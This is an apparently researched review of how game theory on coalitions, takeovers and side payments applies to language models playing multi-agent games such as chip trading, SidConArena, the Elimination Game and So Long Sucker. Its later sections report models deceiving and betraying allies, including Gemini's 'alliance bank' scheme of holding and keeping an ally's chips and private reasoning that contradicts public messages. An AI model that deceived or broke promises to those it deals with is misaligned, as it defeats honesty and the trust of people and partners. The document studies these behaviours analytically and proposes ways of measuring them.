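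The strongest player sometimes survives. With powers of 2, 4, 7 and 10, the top three can safely expel the weakest. The strongest then has 10 of the remaining 21 units, just short of a majority. The other two have 11 and could expel the strongest, but the player with 4 won't help, because in any pair the stronger player has a majority and would expel the weaker.

By the same reasoning, if several players have almost equal power, the stable groups have one, three or seven members. Eight such players would expel one and then stop, because no group of four, five or six would be stable. The Buyout Game also has eight players, but their balances are unequal, so this isn't a prediction for it.

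In a game like the illustration, takeovers can shift power because the winners add the loser's coins to their own. How they split those coins determines whether one winner can then take over the other. Suppose again that players keep their coins when nobody has a majority, and that A, with 50 coins, proposes to B, with 30, that they take C's 20. If A gets even one of those coins, it has more than half of the total and can take everything from B. If B gets all 20, they have 50 each and neither can attack, but A has gained nothing. B should therefore refuse any deal that gives A more coins, and the balances should stay at 50, 30 and 20.

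Once five coins have been paid, A, B and C hold 45, 35 and 20, and a safe deal becomes possible. A and B can take C's coins and end with 50 each. Both gain, and neither can then attack the other. A and C, or B and C, could make the same kind of deal. It works only if the software divides the coins at the moment of the takeover. If the stronger partner collects them first and promises to pay the other's share later, it has a majority in the meantime and no reason to pay.

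By the same test, South made a mistake in the opening scene when it paid for a promise of protection. It had been too rich for East to attack, and giving up those coins made it vulnerable.

### Buying one another out

Some takeovers are sales that the owner can refuse. *Bargaining Foundations of Shapley Value* (Gul, 1989) models bargaining as a series of such sales, in which players buy one another out and combine their resources. The result links this procedure to the Shapley value, which otherwise looks like a rule for fair division.

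In each period, two of the remaining players are picked at random, and one of them is randomly made the proposer. The proposer offers to buy the other player's resources at a certain price. If the other player accepts, they take the money and leave the game, and the proposer then controls the resources of both. If they refuse, both stay in, and a new pair is picked at random in the next period. The payment and the takeover happen together, so the seller doesn't have to trust the proposer to pay later.

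*Backward induction foundations of the Shapley value* (McQuillin and Sugden, 2016) analyses a version with a deadline, in which players collect the value of what they control only at the end, so the game can be solved backwards from the last period. We can apply this method to the first version of the illustration, with 50, 30 and 20 coins and nothing for coalitions without a majority. If plenty of time remains, a player who turns down an offer can expect about its Shapley value from later play, so this is the lowest price it should accept. The table shows what the first meeting leads to. Each row is equally likely.

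| First meeting | Price | A's payoff | B's payoff | C's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A buys out B | 16.7 | 83.3 | 16.7 | 0 |
| B buys out A | 66.7 | 66.7 | 33.3 | 0 |
| A buys out C | 16.7 | 83.3 | 0 | 16.7 |
| C buys out A | 66.7 | 66.7 | 0 | 33.3 |
| B buys out C | 16.7 | 50 | 33.3 | 16.7 |
| C buys out B | 16.7 | 50 | 16.7 | 33.3 |

In the last two rows, B and C have combined but still lack a majority. They need A as much as A needs them, so the two sides split the 100 coins equally. The columns average 66.7, 16.7 and 16.7, which are the Shapley values, but no single row contains that split. B, for example, gets nothing a third of the time, without having made any error, because A and C happened to meet first. To compare a model's results with the Shapley value, researchers would therefore have to average over many games.

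The theory also lets players pay more than they have. In the second row, B has only 30 coins but pays 66.7 for A's resources. A language model couldn't make that purchase in a game without credit. This limit helps rich players and should push the results away from the Shapley values.

Gul's main theorem is that in efficient equilibria, which produce the largest total payoff, players' payoffs approach their Shapley values as the time between meetings shrinks. Hart and Levy (1997), in *Efficiency Does Not Imply Immediate Agreement*, found a gap in the proof. It assumed that every meeting in an efficient equilibrium ends in a deal, since combining resources always creates value.

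Hart and Levy's counterexample has eight players. Two own identical factories, and six own one unit of raw material each. A unit produces value only when the same player controls it and a factory. There is a 1 in 28 chance that the two factory owners meet first. If they do, the group is better off if they don't reach a deal, because owners of raw material are more likely to meet a factory owner when there are two, so production starts sooner. Hart and Levy concluded that Gul's results hold for equilibria in which every meeting ends in agreement, and that the word "efficient" must be removed from the statement of those results.

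A further condition in Gul's version is that two players who merge must expect at least as much together as they did separately. McQuillin and Sugden explain that even then, some equilibria may not lead to the Shapley values. Their own version requires that no merger makes an outsider better off. Under this condition, every equilibrium leads to the Shapley values if the deadline is far enough away. The illustration meets this condition, because C's expectation falls from 16.7 to zero when A and B merge, and A's falls from 66.7 to 50 when B and C merge.

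The prediction is less secure when outsiders gain from other players' mergers, because each player may then prefer to wait while others buy. With five or more players, Gul's weaker condition doesn't guarantee that the version of the game with a deadline has an equilibrium in which payoffs equal the Shapley values.

### Taking without paying

Seizures need a different theory. In Jordan's *Pillage and property* (2006), any coalition can take the wealth of any less powerful coalition, without cost or risk of failure. A coalition's power can depend on its members' wealth, so a seizure can change who is able to seize next. The game has no characteristic function, because what a coalition can obtain depends on who owns what at the time.

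*Strictly monotonic multidimensional sequences and stable sets in pillage games* (2010) sets out the three requirements for a measure of a coalition's power. Power must never fall when the coalition gains members, must never fall when existing members become richer, and must rise when every member does. The simplest measure that meets these requirements is the coalition's total wealth.

Jordan's prediction is a *stable set* of possible divisions of wealth. One division dominates another if the players who would gain from switching to it are more powerful than those who would lose. No division in a stable set dominates another in the set, and every division outside it is dominated by one inside. Jordan proved that a stable set contains only finitely many divisions, and he interpreted such a set as a balance of power that the players themselves create.

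If three players divide 100 coins and a coalition's power is its total wealth, a stable set consists of the divisions 100–0–0, 50–50–0 and 50–25–25, with the players in any order. In 50–25–25, the richest player could overpower either of the others separately. But it could then take over the remaining player too, so the two poorer players have a reason to join forces, and their combined 50 coins are enough to stop it.

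The balances of 50, 30 and 20 are not in this set. B can take C's 20 coins, because B has 30 and A loses nothing by standing aside. The result is 50–50–0, after which neither survivor can attack. Under the earlier rule, which required more than half of *all* the coins, B couldn't have attacked C without A's help, and we expected no takeover at all. The two rules look alike on paper, yet one of them protects C and the other ruins it. (In Jordan's game C might still survive if A chose to defend it, but A's payoff is 50 either way.)

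### Why payments can leave value unclaimed

All these seizures only move coins between players, so they don't affect efficiency. Payments matter more when players could create value together. Economists often expect people who can pay one another to reach the most valuable outcome, because whoever gains can compensate whoever loses, as Ronald Coase argued in 1960. Jackson and Wilkie (2005), in *Endogenous Games and Mechanisms*, show that this argument can fail even when players know everything relevant and can freely make binding offers.

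In this model, each player first announces what it will pay the others for particular moves, and these offers are binding. The players then choose their moves. In one example, two players can each contribute to a shared good at a cost of 5. The first contribution is worth 4 to each player, and the second is worth another 3 to each. If both contribute, each gains 2. If only one contributes, it loses 1 while the other gains 4. If neither contributes, both get zero. Without payments, neither has a reason to contribute.

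Suppose that each player promises the other 2 for contributing. Both can then contribute and end up with 2 each, for the best available total of 4. But the first player can do better by instead promising the second slightly more than 1 for every contribution either of them makes. Having to pay for its own contribution commits the first player not to contribute, while the second still finds it just worthwhile to do so. The first player ends up with almost 3 and the second with almost nothing. Their total is 3 instead of 4, an efficiency of 75 per cent.

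The second player could have used the same strategy. Each can secure almost 3 if it alone makes promises, but an outcome worth 4 in total can't give both of them 3. Jackson and Wilkie show that this rules out the efficient outcome as a stable result of fixed offers. If each player instead gained 3 when both contributed and 1 when neither did, and a lone contributor got 0 while the other got 4, the total of 6 would be enough to give both what they could secure alone, and payments could sustain the efficient outcome. In *Alternate contracts for side payments*, two players who take turns making offers can also sustain some efficient outcomes that simultaneous offers can't.

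With three or more players, cooperation becomes easier to sustain. A player can commit itself by promising to pay each of the others a large sum if it breaks its word. With two players, the other could cancel this promise by offering the same sum back. With three, a player who wanted to cancel it would have to refund what both recipients were due, while receiving only its own share. An outcome can therefore be an equilibrium with payments if it leaves everyone at least as well off as some equilibrium without them.

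This result shows only that an efficient equilibrium exists. The equilibria of the original game survive too, so players can still get stuck in a bad one. The result also considers only one player changing its plans at a time. If all players but one can coordinate, they can undo the remaining player's commitment, and the difficulties of the two-player case return. Language models that can message one another in private may be able to coordinate in this way. In most of their games, a payment is also just a gift of coins, with no enforceable condition.

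### Which moves would be mistakes?

Some moves are errors under any of these theories if the player wants to end with as many coins as possible. A's gift of five coins in the illustration was an error because A gave up a veto and got nothing enforceable in return. Joining a stronger partner who could attack next is also an error, unless a later threat or rule would restrain that partner. Selling assets for less than the player could expect to get by waiting is a third error, but researchers can only show this if they can calculate what waiting was worth.

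A bad result is much weaker evidence of poor play. B's payoff of zero in the buyout game was due to chance. Turning down a deal may be sensible even when the deal would create value at once, as the example of the two factory owners showed. Two players who can make binding payments may also fail to reach the largest total even though each made the best choice available to it.

Game theory often doesn't determine which partner a player should choose. When three players hold 45, 35 and 20 coins and can divide the spoils safely, any two of them could form a coalition, so a model that picks the richer partner has made no error. A model that abandons its first partner for a better offer before the deal is closed hasn't made one either, because the core is empty and a better offer is always possible. These choices are useful to researchers because the incentives don't explain why a model would consistently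 side with the rich or consistently turn on the poorest.

A player's best move also depends on what it believes about the others. The theories assume that everyone reasons correctly and expects the same of everyone else. If A suspects that B can't see the danger in the pact, A has good reason to propose it even though B ought to refuse. B would be making a mistake by accepting, but A would be trying to exploit B. Researchers could have a model play both roles to tell whether it understood this.

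Under a winner-take-all rule, B has no reason to protect its 30 coins and loses nothing by risking them on A's honesty. A already leads, so it benefits from leaving things as they are. C may only be able to decide which of the others wins, and the theory doesn't determine whom it will help.

Breaking an unenforced promise on the last turn is also not a mistake in this sense if doing so earns the player more. Earlier in the game, either keeping or breaking a promise can be reasonable, depending on how the other players would respond. A model that loses 25 coins by keeping its word on the last turn has played worse by the standard of its instructions, though many people would prefer to deal with it.

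## Do language models use trades and payments to create value together?

A trade, unlike a seizure of coins, can make both players richer if they value the same goods differently. Language models find such trades. In one experiment, three copies of GPT-4o obtained between 54 and 69 per cent of the largest possible gain, about as much as three people did. It is harder to tell whether the models understood what the others wanted or gave in too easily.

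### Measuring the value of a trade

Suppose East and South each hold ten red and ten green chips. A green chip is worth $0.50 to each, but a red chip is worth $0.20 to East and $0.80 to South. East gives South five red chips for four green ones.

| Player | Gives up | Receives | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| East | 5 red, worth $1.00 to East | 4 green, worth $2.00 | $1.00 |
| South | 4 green, worth $2.00 | 5 red, worth $4.00 to South | $2.00 |

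The trade creates a surplus of $3.00, because five red chips move to a player who values each one $0.60 more than East does. The green chips are a transfer that adds nothing to the total, but without them East would have no reason to give up its red chips.

If player *i* holds *a*ᵢ(*g*) chips of colour *g* and values each at *v*ᵢ(*g*), its holdings are worth

*w*ᵢ = Σ *v*ᵢ(*g*) × *a*ᵢ(*g*),

where the sum runs over the colours. Adding up all players' holdings gives the total *W*, and

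efficiency = (*W* at the end − *W* at the start) / (largest possible *W* − *W* at the start).

Suppose North joins, also starting with ten chips of each colour and valuing a red chip at $0.50. Giving South all 30 red chips would create the most value, $9.00. But to avoid a loss, East needs at least four green chips for its ten red ones and North needs at least ten for its own, and South has only ten green chips. The best result that leaves nobody worse off is for South to buy all of East's red chips and six of North's, which creates a surplus of $7.80. If East and South make their one trade and there are no others, efficiency is 3.00 / 7.80, or 38 per cent.

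This measure is undefined when players compete for a fixed prize. In Murphy's Agent Island, one of seven players wins whatever they do, so there is no surplus to create and the formula gives zero divided by zero. If all seven start with equal chances and two form an alliance that raises each ally's chance to one in four, the other five are left with one in ten each. Players in such a game can cooperate only against other players. The same is true of Cattle Trade if we count wins, because a sale that creates points for the leader raises its chance of winning by as much as it lowers the others' combined chances.

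Testing whether models create value together therefore requires games in which players keep what they earn. The two games below allow trades but not takeovers.

### People, language models and programs trading chips

In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, Qian, Zhu and colleagues ran the coloured-chip game with two, three or four colours. The game has three rounds, and each of the three players makes one offer per round. An offer proposes trading a number of chips of one colour for a number of another. The other two players decide privately and at the same time whether to accept. If both accept, the software picks one of them at random, so the proposer cannot choose its partner. Everyone sees all the chips and all past trades, but not what the chips are worth to the others. Players cannot send messages.

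A total of 216 people in the United States played in groups of three. Each person played two games, making 144 games overall, and received $4 plus the surplus they earned. Qian and colleagues then replayed the games from the same starting positions with GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and purpose-built statistical programs, which they call Bayesian agents. The language models played *mirror matches*, in which the same model fills every seat. They used either a basic prompt, adapted from the human instructions, or a "refined" one that had the model draft three offers and pick the best.

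A Bayesian agent starts by assigning a probability to each value that a chip might have to the other players. For every possible offer, it multiplies its own gain by the chance that somebody will accept, and it makes the offer with the highest expected gain. It accepts any offer from which it gains. After each response, it rules out the values that would have led to a different response. For example, if South refuses to give five red chips for $2 worth of green ones, the others conclude that a red chip is worth at least $0.40 to South.

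Qian and colleagues calculated the largest possible surplus with linear programming, a standard method for finding the highest total under a set of limits. As in the example with North, no chips may appear or disappear and nobody may end up worse off. The calculation assumes that a planner knows everyone's values, and it ignores the turn limit and the rule that each offer must swap one colour for another. Qian and colleagues also cite a theorem by Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), which implies that no bargaining procedure can guarantee the full surplus when players have private values and an incentive to conceal them. If players reach an efficiency of 60 per cent, some of the remaining 40 per cent may therefore have been impossible for them to obtain.

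| Group | Two colours | Three colours | Four colours |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 59% | 54% |
| GPT-4o | 69% | 62% | 54% |
| GPT-4o, refined prompt | 68% | 64% | 58% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 42% | 42% | 37% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, refined prompt | 45% | 43% | 33% |
| Bayesian agents | 74% | 80% | 73% |

The standard errors are between 2 and 6 percentage points. With the basic prompt, GPT-4o's results did not differ significantly from people's in any of the three versions. Gemini 1.5 Pro achieved about 70 per cent as much as people did, although in the two-colour game this gap could be due to chance. Only GPT-4o did about as well as people, although Qian and colleagues conclude that language models did so overall. The refined prompt made little difference, except that it lowered Gemini 1.5 Pro's result with four colours.

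The Bayesian agents did best in every version, though with two colours their lead over people could be due to chance. They assumed that the other players would accept any offer that left them better off. This was correct because the other players were also Bayesian agents, an advantage they might not have elsewhere. The published algorithm also has no nine-turn limit and runs until no worthwhile trade is left. If Qian and colleagues ran it that way, the Bayesian agents had more chances to trade than the people or the language models.

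### Different offers with similar totals

The offers differed much more than the totals. Qian and colleagues describe acceptance rates in words rather than numbers, reporting that language models usually accepted one another's offers, people were more likely to refuse, and the Bayesian agents refused often. The averages below come from the three-colour game.

| Group | Proposer's gain when accepted | Proposer's gain asked for when refused | Chips given per chip received, accepted offers |
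|---|---|---|---|
| People | $1.21 | $1.83 | 1.04 |
| GPT-4o | $0.44 | $0.35 | 1.77 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $0.33 | $0.53 | 1.39 |
| Bayesian agents | $3.17 | $3.39 | 0.94 |

People tended to offer about as many chips as they asked for. Equal numbers look fair when players can't see what a chip is worth to each other, but the gains may be unequal. If East gives North one red chip for one green chip, East gains $0.30 and North gains nothing.

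GPT-4o offered about seven chips for every four it received, and earned little from each of its own proposals. Since its three copies together did as well as three people, much of the value probably went to whichever copy accepted. In a mirror match, this kind of generosity costs a model nothing on average, because each copy also receives generous offers from the other two. Against a Bayesian agent, GPT-4o would make the same concessions and get few in return. (How strong and weak models divide a surplus is a separate question.)

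The language models probably did not mean to be generous. They were instructed to make as much money as possible and never to propose a trade at a loss. Yet in the two-colour game, Gemini 1.5 Pro lost about $0.30 on average when another copy accepted its offer. Poor arithmetic is a simpler explanation. Before people submitted an offer, they saw what their chips would be worth if somebody accepted it, but the models had to work this out for themselves. When the models received an offer, they were shown how much they would gain or lose, which made accepting a good offer much easier than making one. A fairer comparison would also give them this figure when they make offers.

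Qian and colleagues suggest other reasons for the concessions. The models may have learned from cooperative dialogues, in which avoiding friction is rewarded, or they may have learned to avoid unequal outcomes. Their training may also have made them cautious and passive. The experiment can't separate these explanations from one another or from bad arithmetic.

Players also sometimes accepted offers too early. Qian and colleagues calculated what players would have earned if they had made a different decision at some point in the game. In one example, a player accepted an offer on the first turn and ended with chips worth $10.80, but could have reached $11.00 by refusing it and accepting a better offer on the second turn. Language models missed slightly more gains this way than the other groups did.

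The human results also have more than one possible explanation. Qian and colleagues emphasise fairness and cooperation as motives, partly because of what people wrote in a survey after the game. But when the researchers sorted the strategies people described, 112 answers were about profit, 56 about collaboration and 55 about collecting particular colours. People who wanted only money might still have offered equal numbers of chips because they expected others to accept those offers.

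Avoiding losses isn't enough to make trading efficient. Qian and colleagues also tested two smaller models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and o4-mini, which rarely proposed a trade at a loss. About 90 per cent of their offers swapped one chip for one other chip, and their total surplus was well below that of people or GPT-4o. In the example with North, East and South, nine one-chip swaps could create at most $4.50 of the possible $7.80, because three of the nine offers would have to come from North, who has less to gain from trade.

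GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro date from 2024. The evidence on newer models and on trades with delayed benefits comes from a more complicated game.

### Trade with production and investment

*SidConArena* (Feng, Chen and He, 2026) adapts the board game Sidereal Confluence for language models. Each player runs a different economy, with "converters" that turn some resources into others, such as three units of energy into one of hypertech. No player produces enough of the right inputs to use all its converters, so a player with two units of energy may gain far more from a third unit than the seller loses.

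Every turn has three phases. Players first negotiate in ordinary language and make offers that become binding once both sides accept. They then run their converters. Finally, they bid for colonies and technologies, which can increase production on later turns, using ships, another resource they can trade. Bids are secret, and the highest bidder chooses first and pays its full bid, even if the asset's minimum price is lower. A player that bids eight ships and picks an asset with a minimum price of three therefore pays five extra ships to choose first.

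When the game ends, the software adds up the value of what each player holds. The total isn't fixed, so a good trade can raise the final value of both sides' holdings. Players compete for colonies and technologies, but these come from a common supply, so winning one isn't a takeover.

Feng and colleagues ran mirror matches, in which copies of the same model play each other, and games that mixed different models. Gemini 3 Flash Preview and GPT-5 did best in the mirror matches. GPT-4o-mini did much worse, and so did GLM-4.7, although it is a fairly recent model. Feng and colleagues chart the scores without printing the figures. They also don't calculate the largest possible total, so readers can tell from the scores that one group of players became richer than another, but not how much value both groups missed.

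Feng and colleagues based the mixed tournament on 20 games with randomly assigned models and rated each model with a version of the Elo system from chess. Every model started at 1,500 points, and one model's rating could rise only if another's fell. A trade that makes two players equally richer doesn't change which of them finishes ahead, so it doesn't affect their ratings against each other. The tournament therefore has the same problem as a game with a fixed prize. The researchers could measure joint value by comparing the combined wealth of tables with different models in the same 20 games, although so few games would give only a rough answer.

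The models ranked slightly differently in mirror matches and mixed games. Feng and colleagues suggest that a model that does well among its own copies may do worse against other models if it overpays at auction or accepts trades that look reasonable but help a rival more. A model with middling results in mirror matches may do better in mixed games if it bargains harder.

#### What the models got wrong

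The models nearly always made valid moves, but they sometimes put strange prices on ships, which the rules listed as worth about one unit each. Feng and colleagues give four examples of such prices.

| Model | Exchange or offer | Listed value given | Listed value received |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Gave DeepSeek v3.2 three industry for one ship | 3 | 1 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | Gave Claude Opus 4 one ship for two culture | 1 | 2 |
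| Qwen-Plus | Offered one ship for four culture and one biotech | 1 | 5.5 |
| Claude Opus 4 | Offered two food for one ship | 2 | 1 |

Feng and colleagues think the models relied on what they had learned about ships in training instead of the listed values, but the examples are only weak evidence of this. In the second exchange, Feng and colleagues fault DeepSeek v3.2 for giving up a ship, but by the listed values it gained one unit and Claude Opus 4 overpaid. Qwen-Plus may simply have started with a high price, although it described the offer as fair. A ship can also be worth more than one unit just before an auction, if it wins a colony that produces for the rest of the game. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that ships can have this strategic value, but to show that a model paid too much, they would need to track what it did with the ship. They also picked the examples by hand and don't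 claim that such prices were typical.

Even a clear mistake about price need not reduce efficiency. By the listed values, GPT-4o-mini lost two units and DeepSeek v3.2 gained two. The total falls only if the industry would have been more useful to GPT-4o-mini, for example because it could no longer run a converter. (This exchange also suggests that the software only checks that both sides agree and have the goods. The formal rules require each trade to raise the estimated value of both players' holdings.)

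Another common weakness was accepting the first reasonable offer. In one game, several players wanted a scarce hypertech token, and its owner sold it to the first bidder without making a counteroffer or asking the others for bids. Feng and colleagues conclude that the owner missed a chance to use its bargaining power. Letting the buyers compete might also have created more total value. If the token was worth four units to the first bidder and seven to another, for example, selling it to the first wasted three units unless they traded it again.

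Poor investment reduced the total more directly. Typically, a model saved a balanced stock of resources, which looked sensible on each turn, but failed to buy productive assets early. By the end, it had little capacity to turn its resources into points. Trading well on each turn wouldn't have fixed this, because the model lacked the assets that would have made later trades and production more valuable.

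The models may have been polite partly because of the harness. It passes negotiation to a separate trading module, whose task includes finding trades that benefit both sides, and Qwen-Plus referred to a "fairness check" when it made its offer. The same models might bargain harder under different instructions. Feng and colleagues gave every model the same set-up, so the instructions can't easily explain the differences between models, but they could explain why so many were accommodating.

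### Does high efficiency mean that a model is cooperative?

Agents can create value together without concern for one another. Qian and colleagues programmed Bayesian agents only to maximise their own gains, yet these agents achieved the highest efficiency. Each agent had to find trades that others would accept, so pursuing its own profit also created value for its trading partners.

A model that concedes too much can reach the same total as one that bargains well. Here is the trade between East and South at three prices.

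| South pays for five red chips | East's gain | South's gain | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 green | $1.00 | $2.00 | $3.00 |
| 2 green | $0.00 | $3.00 | $3.00 |
| 1 green | −$0.50 | $3.50 | $3.00 |

East might ask for four green chips because it understands mutual gain, settle for two to avoid a refusal, or take one because it can't multiply. Efficiency is the same in all three cases. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a study of bargaining in supply chains, cites other research from the same year in which language models were more eager than people to reach agreement. This raised efficiency but may have made the results less equal.

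Efficiency also measures the group's performance rather than any single player's. *Choose Your Agent* (2026), which uses the chip game to study people who negotiate with help from AI, notes that a player can gain only through a trade that another player accepts. If a model does well in a mixed game, its partners may have made the good offers. Trades in both games were binding, so high efficiency is not evidence that a model would keep a promise.

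Qian and colleagues may already have some of the data needed to tell whether a proposer understands mutual gain or is only conceding to get agreement. They know what every chip was worth to each player, so they could report the proposer's and recipient's gains for every offer, including refused ones. A proposer who understands mutual gain should usually move chips towards players who value them more and keep some of the gain. One who only wants agreement may offer trades that reduce the players' combined value, which skill at finding joint gains can't explain. For example, if East gives South ten green chips for five red ones, South gains $1.00 and will probably accept, but East loses $4.00.

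A further experiment could let East choose between two trades and show it both players' gains, information that helped Siegel and Fouraker's subjects. Suppose one trade gives East $1.00 and South $0.50, while the other gives East $0.90 and South $2.00. If East chooses the second, it gives up ten cents to create another $1.40 of surplus. In a second test, East could take $1.00 and leave South $2.00, or take nothing and leave South $3.00. If East takes nothing, it creates no extra value and only gives its dollar to South. A model that chooses the more valuable trade in the first test and keeps its dollar in the second would be better evidence of an interest in joint gains than any total from a mirror match.

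Researchers could also change the instructions. If telling a model to maximise everybody's combined earnings does not raise them above what it achieves when told to maximise its own, skill rather than willingness probably limits its efficiency. If GPT-4o still offered seven chips for four after the harness had shown it how little it would earn, bad arithmetic would no longer be a good explanation.

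## How do language models form coalitions, and when do they break them?

The trades in the chip game and in SidConArena were binding, so players didn't have to trust each other to deliver. Coalitions, however, usually rest on promises that no rule enforces. One player agrees to leave another alone, vote with it or look after its assets, and the others learn over the next few turns whether it will keep its word. Language models often propose such alliances when a game lets them talk. It is harder to tell whether a model betrayed an ally, and whether the rules left it any choice.

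### Counting betrayals

The most direct measure is the share of promises that a player keeps:

promise-keeping rate = promises kept / (promises kept + promises broken).

Promises that never came due, for example because the ally left the game first, belong in neither count. It is easy to check whether a model kept a promise such as "I won't attack you before turn ten", but a promise as vague as "we should look out for each other" is almost impossible to break, so a model that makes only vague promises can get a perfect score. A model that makes no promises gets no score. The rate also counts a broken promise the same whether it cost the ally one coin or 25.

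Researchers can measure betrayal without interpreting messages by counting how often a player acts against someone it has talked to in private. If East and South exchange private messages and East later votes South out, that counts as one betrayal, even if East used the conversation to turn down an alliance or to warn South about the vote.

A third measure compares a player's private reasoning with its messages. It can detect deception that never led to a move, but it misses any plan the model didn't write down. A model's written reasoning also doesn't always match what produced its move.

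The three measures can disagree about the same events, as four variations on the opening scene show.

| What East does | Broken promise? | Move against a private partner? | Reasoning contradicts message? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promises not to attack South and means it, then changes its mind and attacks | Yes | Yes | No |
| Promises not to attack while planning to, but never gets the chance | No | No | Yes |
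| Writes "let's look after each other" with no plan in mind, then attacks | Unclear | Yes | No |
| Promises peace until turn five, then attacks on turn six as planned | No | Yes | No |

### The Elimination Game

The Elimination Game, whose description Ecosyste.ms reproduces, used the second measure in early 2025. It has votes but no payments or takeovers. Eight models play. In each round, every player makes a public statement of up to 80 words, ranks the others as partners for private talks, and exchanges short private messages in three stages. Everyone then votes in secret, and the player with the most votes is eliminated. When two players remain, the eliminated players choose the winner.

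The benchmark measures how often each model betrayed a private partner and how often private partners betrayed it. A model that rarely betrays anyone but is often betrayed may be too trusting. If both rates are high, the model may just talk to many players, so that nearly every vote it casts or receives involves a former partner.

Surviving longer also raises a model's betrayal rate. With three players left, each has probably talked to both of the others and must vote against one of them, so even a player that has kept every promise would count as a traitor. In the first round, a player with one private partner would vote against that partner only one time in seven if it voted at random. A fairer measure would subtract the rate expected from random voting in each round.

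GPT-4.5 Preview and Claude 3.7 Sonnet led the table of 24 models, all now out of date. The benchmark's creator also published messages chosen to entertain. In one, Claude 3.7 Sonnet called a player its closest ally but wanted to drop that player, who would be too strong in the final. In another, DeepSeek R1 suggested that it and its partner keep a third player's trust until they were ready to turn on that player. Several players complained that an ally had passed on their private messages, which vote counts would not show.

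Betrayal can hurt a player's chances of winning this game because the betrayed players choose the winner. DeepSeek R1 used this in its final appeals by accusing its opponent of putting self-interest before loyalty. A player that expects to reach the final therefore has some reason to treat its allies well, or at least to avoid casting the deciding vote against them.

### So Long Sucker

Mel Hausner, John Nash, Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik devised So Long Sucker in 1950. Each of four players starts with seven chips of their own colour. On each turn, a player adds a chip to a pile or starts a new one, then usually chooses who moves next from those whose colours are not in that pile. When two chips of the same colour are played in a row on a pile, the player of that colour captures the pile, removes one of its chips from the game and keeps the rest.

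Players call captured chips of other colours "prisoners", and can play them or give them away. A player who has to move but has no chips is out, unless another player donates a prisoner. The last player left wins. Giving away a prisoner is a transfer, and capturing chips is a partial takeover, because the player takes chips on the table but not those in an opponent's hand.

Suppose a pile consists of one yellow chip. Blue puts a blue chip on top and gives the move to Red. If Red wants to help, it starts a new pile with one of its chips and gives the move back to Blue. Blue captures the first pile by playing another blue chip on it, then takes back its own two chips and removes the yellow one from the game. Red's chip stays on the table. Red could have covered the blue chip instead, but it helped in the hope of a later favour, which no rule obliges Blue to return.

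Players can hardly capture anything without this kind of help, but only one of them can win, so no alliance can last until the end. In coalition theory's terms, no group of two or more is self-enforcing. At some point, each player has to attack its remaining ally or let it run out of chips.

The rules don't force anyone to lie, though. Blue could promise to help Red only until Yellow is out, and keep that promise. People who know the game disagree about whether an honest player could win. In an online discussion of the test described below, one argued that players do well by avoiding commitments and appealing to everyone's self-interest. Another, speaking from experience, insisted that a winner has to make at least one alliance in bad faith. A designer could test this by telling one player to make only promises it intends to keep and comparing its win rate with the same model's win rate without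 the instruction.

### The games of January 2026

*We Made AI Play a 1950s Betrayal Game*, a web article from January 2026, reports on 162 games of So Long Sucker that a developer ran with four models. The models were Google's Gemini 3 Flash, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 32B. Gemini filled every seat in 16 of the games. In the other 146, the models played one another with three, five or seven chips each. The players could send messages and use a tool for private reasoning.

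The developer later published a second article, also called *We Made AI Play a 1950s Betrayal Game*, which gives different win rates for the games with seven chips and doesn't explain the change.

| Model | 3 chips | 5 chips | 7 chips, second article | 7 chips, first article |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 9% | 40% | 70% | 90% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 67% | 40% | 20% | 10% |
| Qwen3 32B | 19% | 15% | 0% | Not given |
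| Kimi K2 | 5% | 5% | 10% | Not given |

All the figures for seven chips are multiples of ten, so there may have been only ten such games. If so, Gemini's wins differ by two between the two versions, and a 95 per cent confidence interval around seven wins in ten would run from about 35 to 93 per cent.

In both versions, Gemini did badly in short games of about 17 turns and well in long ones of about 54. The developer concluded that Gemini's manipulation had more time to work in the long games. But longer games also reward planning captures and keeping track of chips, so Gemini might have won without deceiving anyone. Running the same games without messages would help separate the two explanations, because lies could hardly explain Gemini's success if it still won 70 per cent of them.

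#### The alliance bank

In its best-known scheme, Gemini offered to hold an ally's chips for safekeeping in what it called an "alliance bank" and promised to return them once the board was clear. It later announced that the bank had closed and kept the chips. The ally had made the same mistake as South in the opening scene.

The developer's claim that Gemini never technically lied, and misled its allies only by omission and framing, seems too generous. Gemini's promise to return chips was false if it already intended to keep them, and if it only decided to keep them later, it still broke its word.

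The phrase "alliance bank" appeared 23 times in games between different models. One conversation can contain it several times, so the scheme appeared in at most 23 of the 146 games and perhaps in far fewer. These counts don't show how many chips the models transferred or how many of those games Gemini won.

In the 16 mirror matches, the four copies of Gemini never used the phrase. They talked instead about "rotation", meaning taking turns fairly, and mentioned it 377 times, compared with 12 times in the other games. The developer concluded that Gemini cooperates with players it expects to reciprocate and exploits those it sees as weak.

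A simpler explanation is that copies of the same model tend to write alike and may readily accept one another's suggestions, so once one proposes a rotation, the others repeat the word. This could happen even if none of them had judged how strong the others were. To test the developer's explanation, researchers could have Gemini play with a program that writes like Gemini but plays badly. If weakness determines whom Gemini exploits, it should exploit the program despite its familiar style.

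The developer also points out that each copy won about a quarter of the mirror matches. This doesn't show that the copies treated one another fairly, because identical players would win equally often however badly they behaved, as long as no seat had an advantage. Every match still had three losers, and researchers would need to look at the last turns of each game to see whether the winner had abandoned the rotation and whether it had promised not to.

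#### Private plans and suspicious phrases

The developer found 107 cases in which a model's private reasoning contradicted its public messages. In one, Gemini planned to eliminate Yellow with Blue's help and then betray Blue, but told Yellow that they could both win. That message contradicted Gemini's plan and was false under the rules, which allow only one winner. This is good evidence that Gemini could deliberately deceive another player.

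The total of 107 contradictions can't be used to compare models, because it depends on how often each model used the private tool. GPT-OSS never used it in 146 games, so it could not have contributed any. The developer classed Gemini as a liar and GPT-OSS as a bullshitter, using the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's distinction between liars, who know the truth and misrepresent it, and bullshitters, who don't care what is true. But a model may plan its deception without using an optional tool. To compare models, researchers would have to record reasoning from all of them and divide each model's contradictions by the number of its messages that have recorded reasoning.

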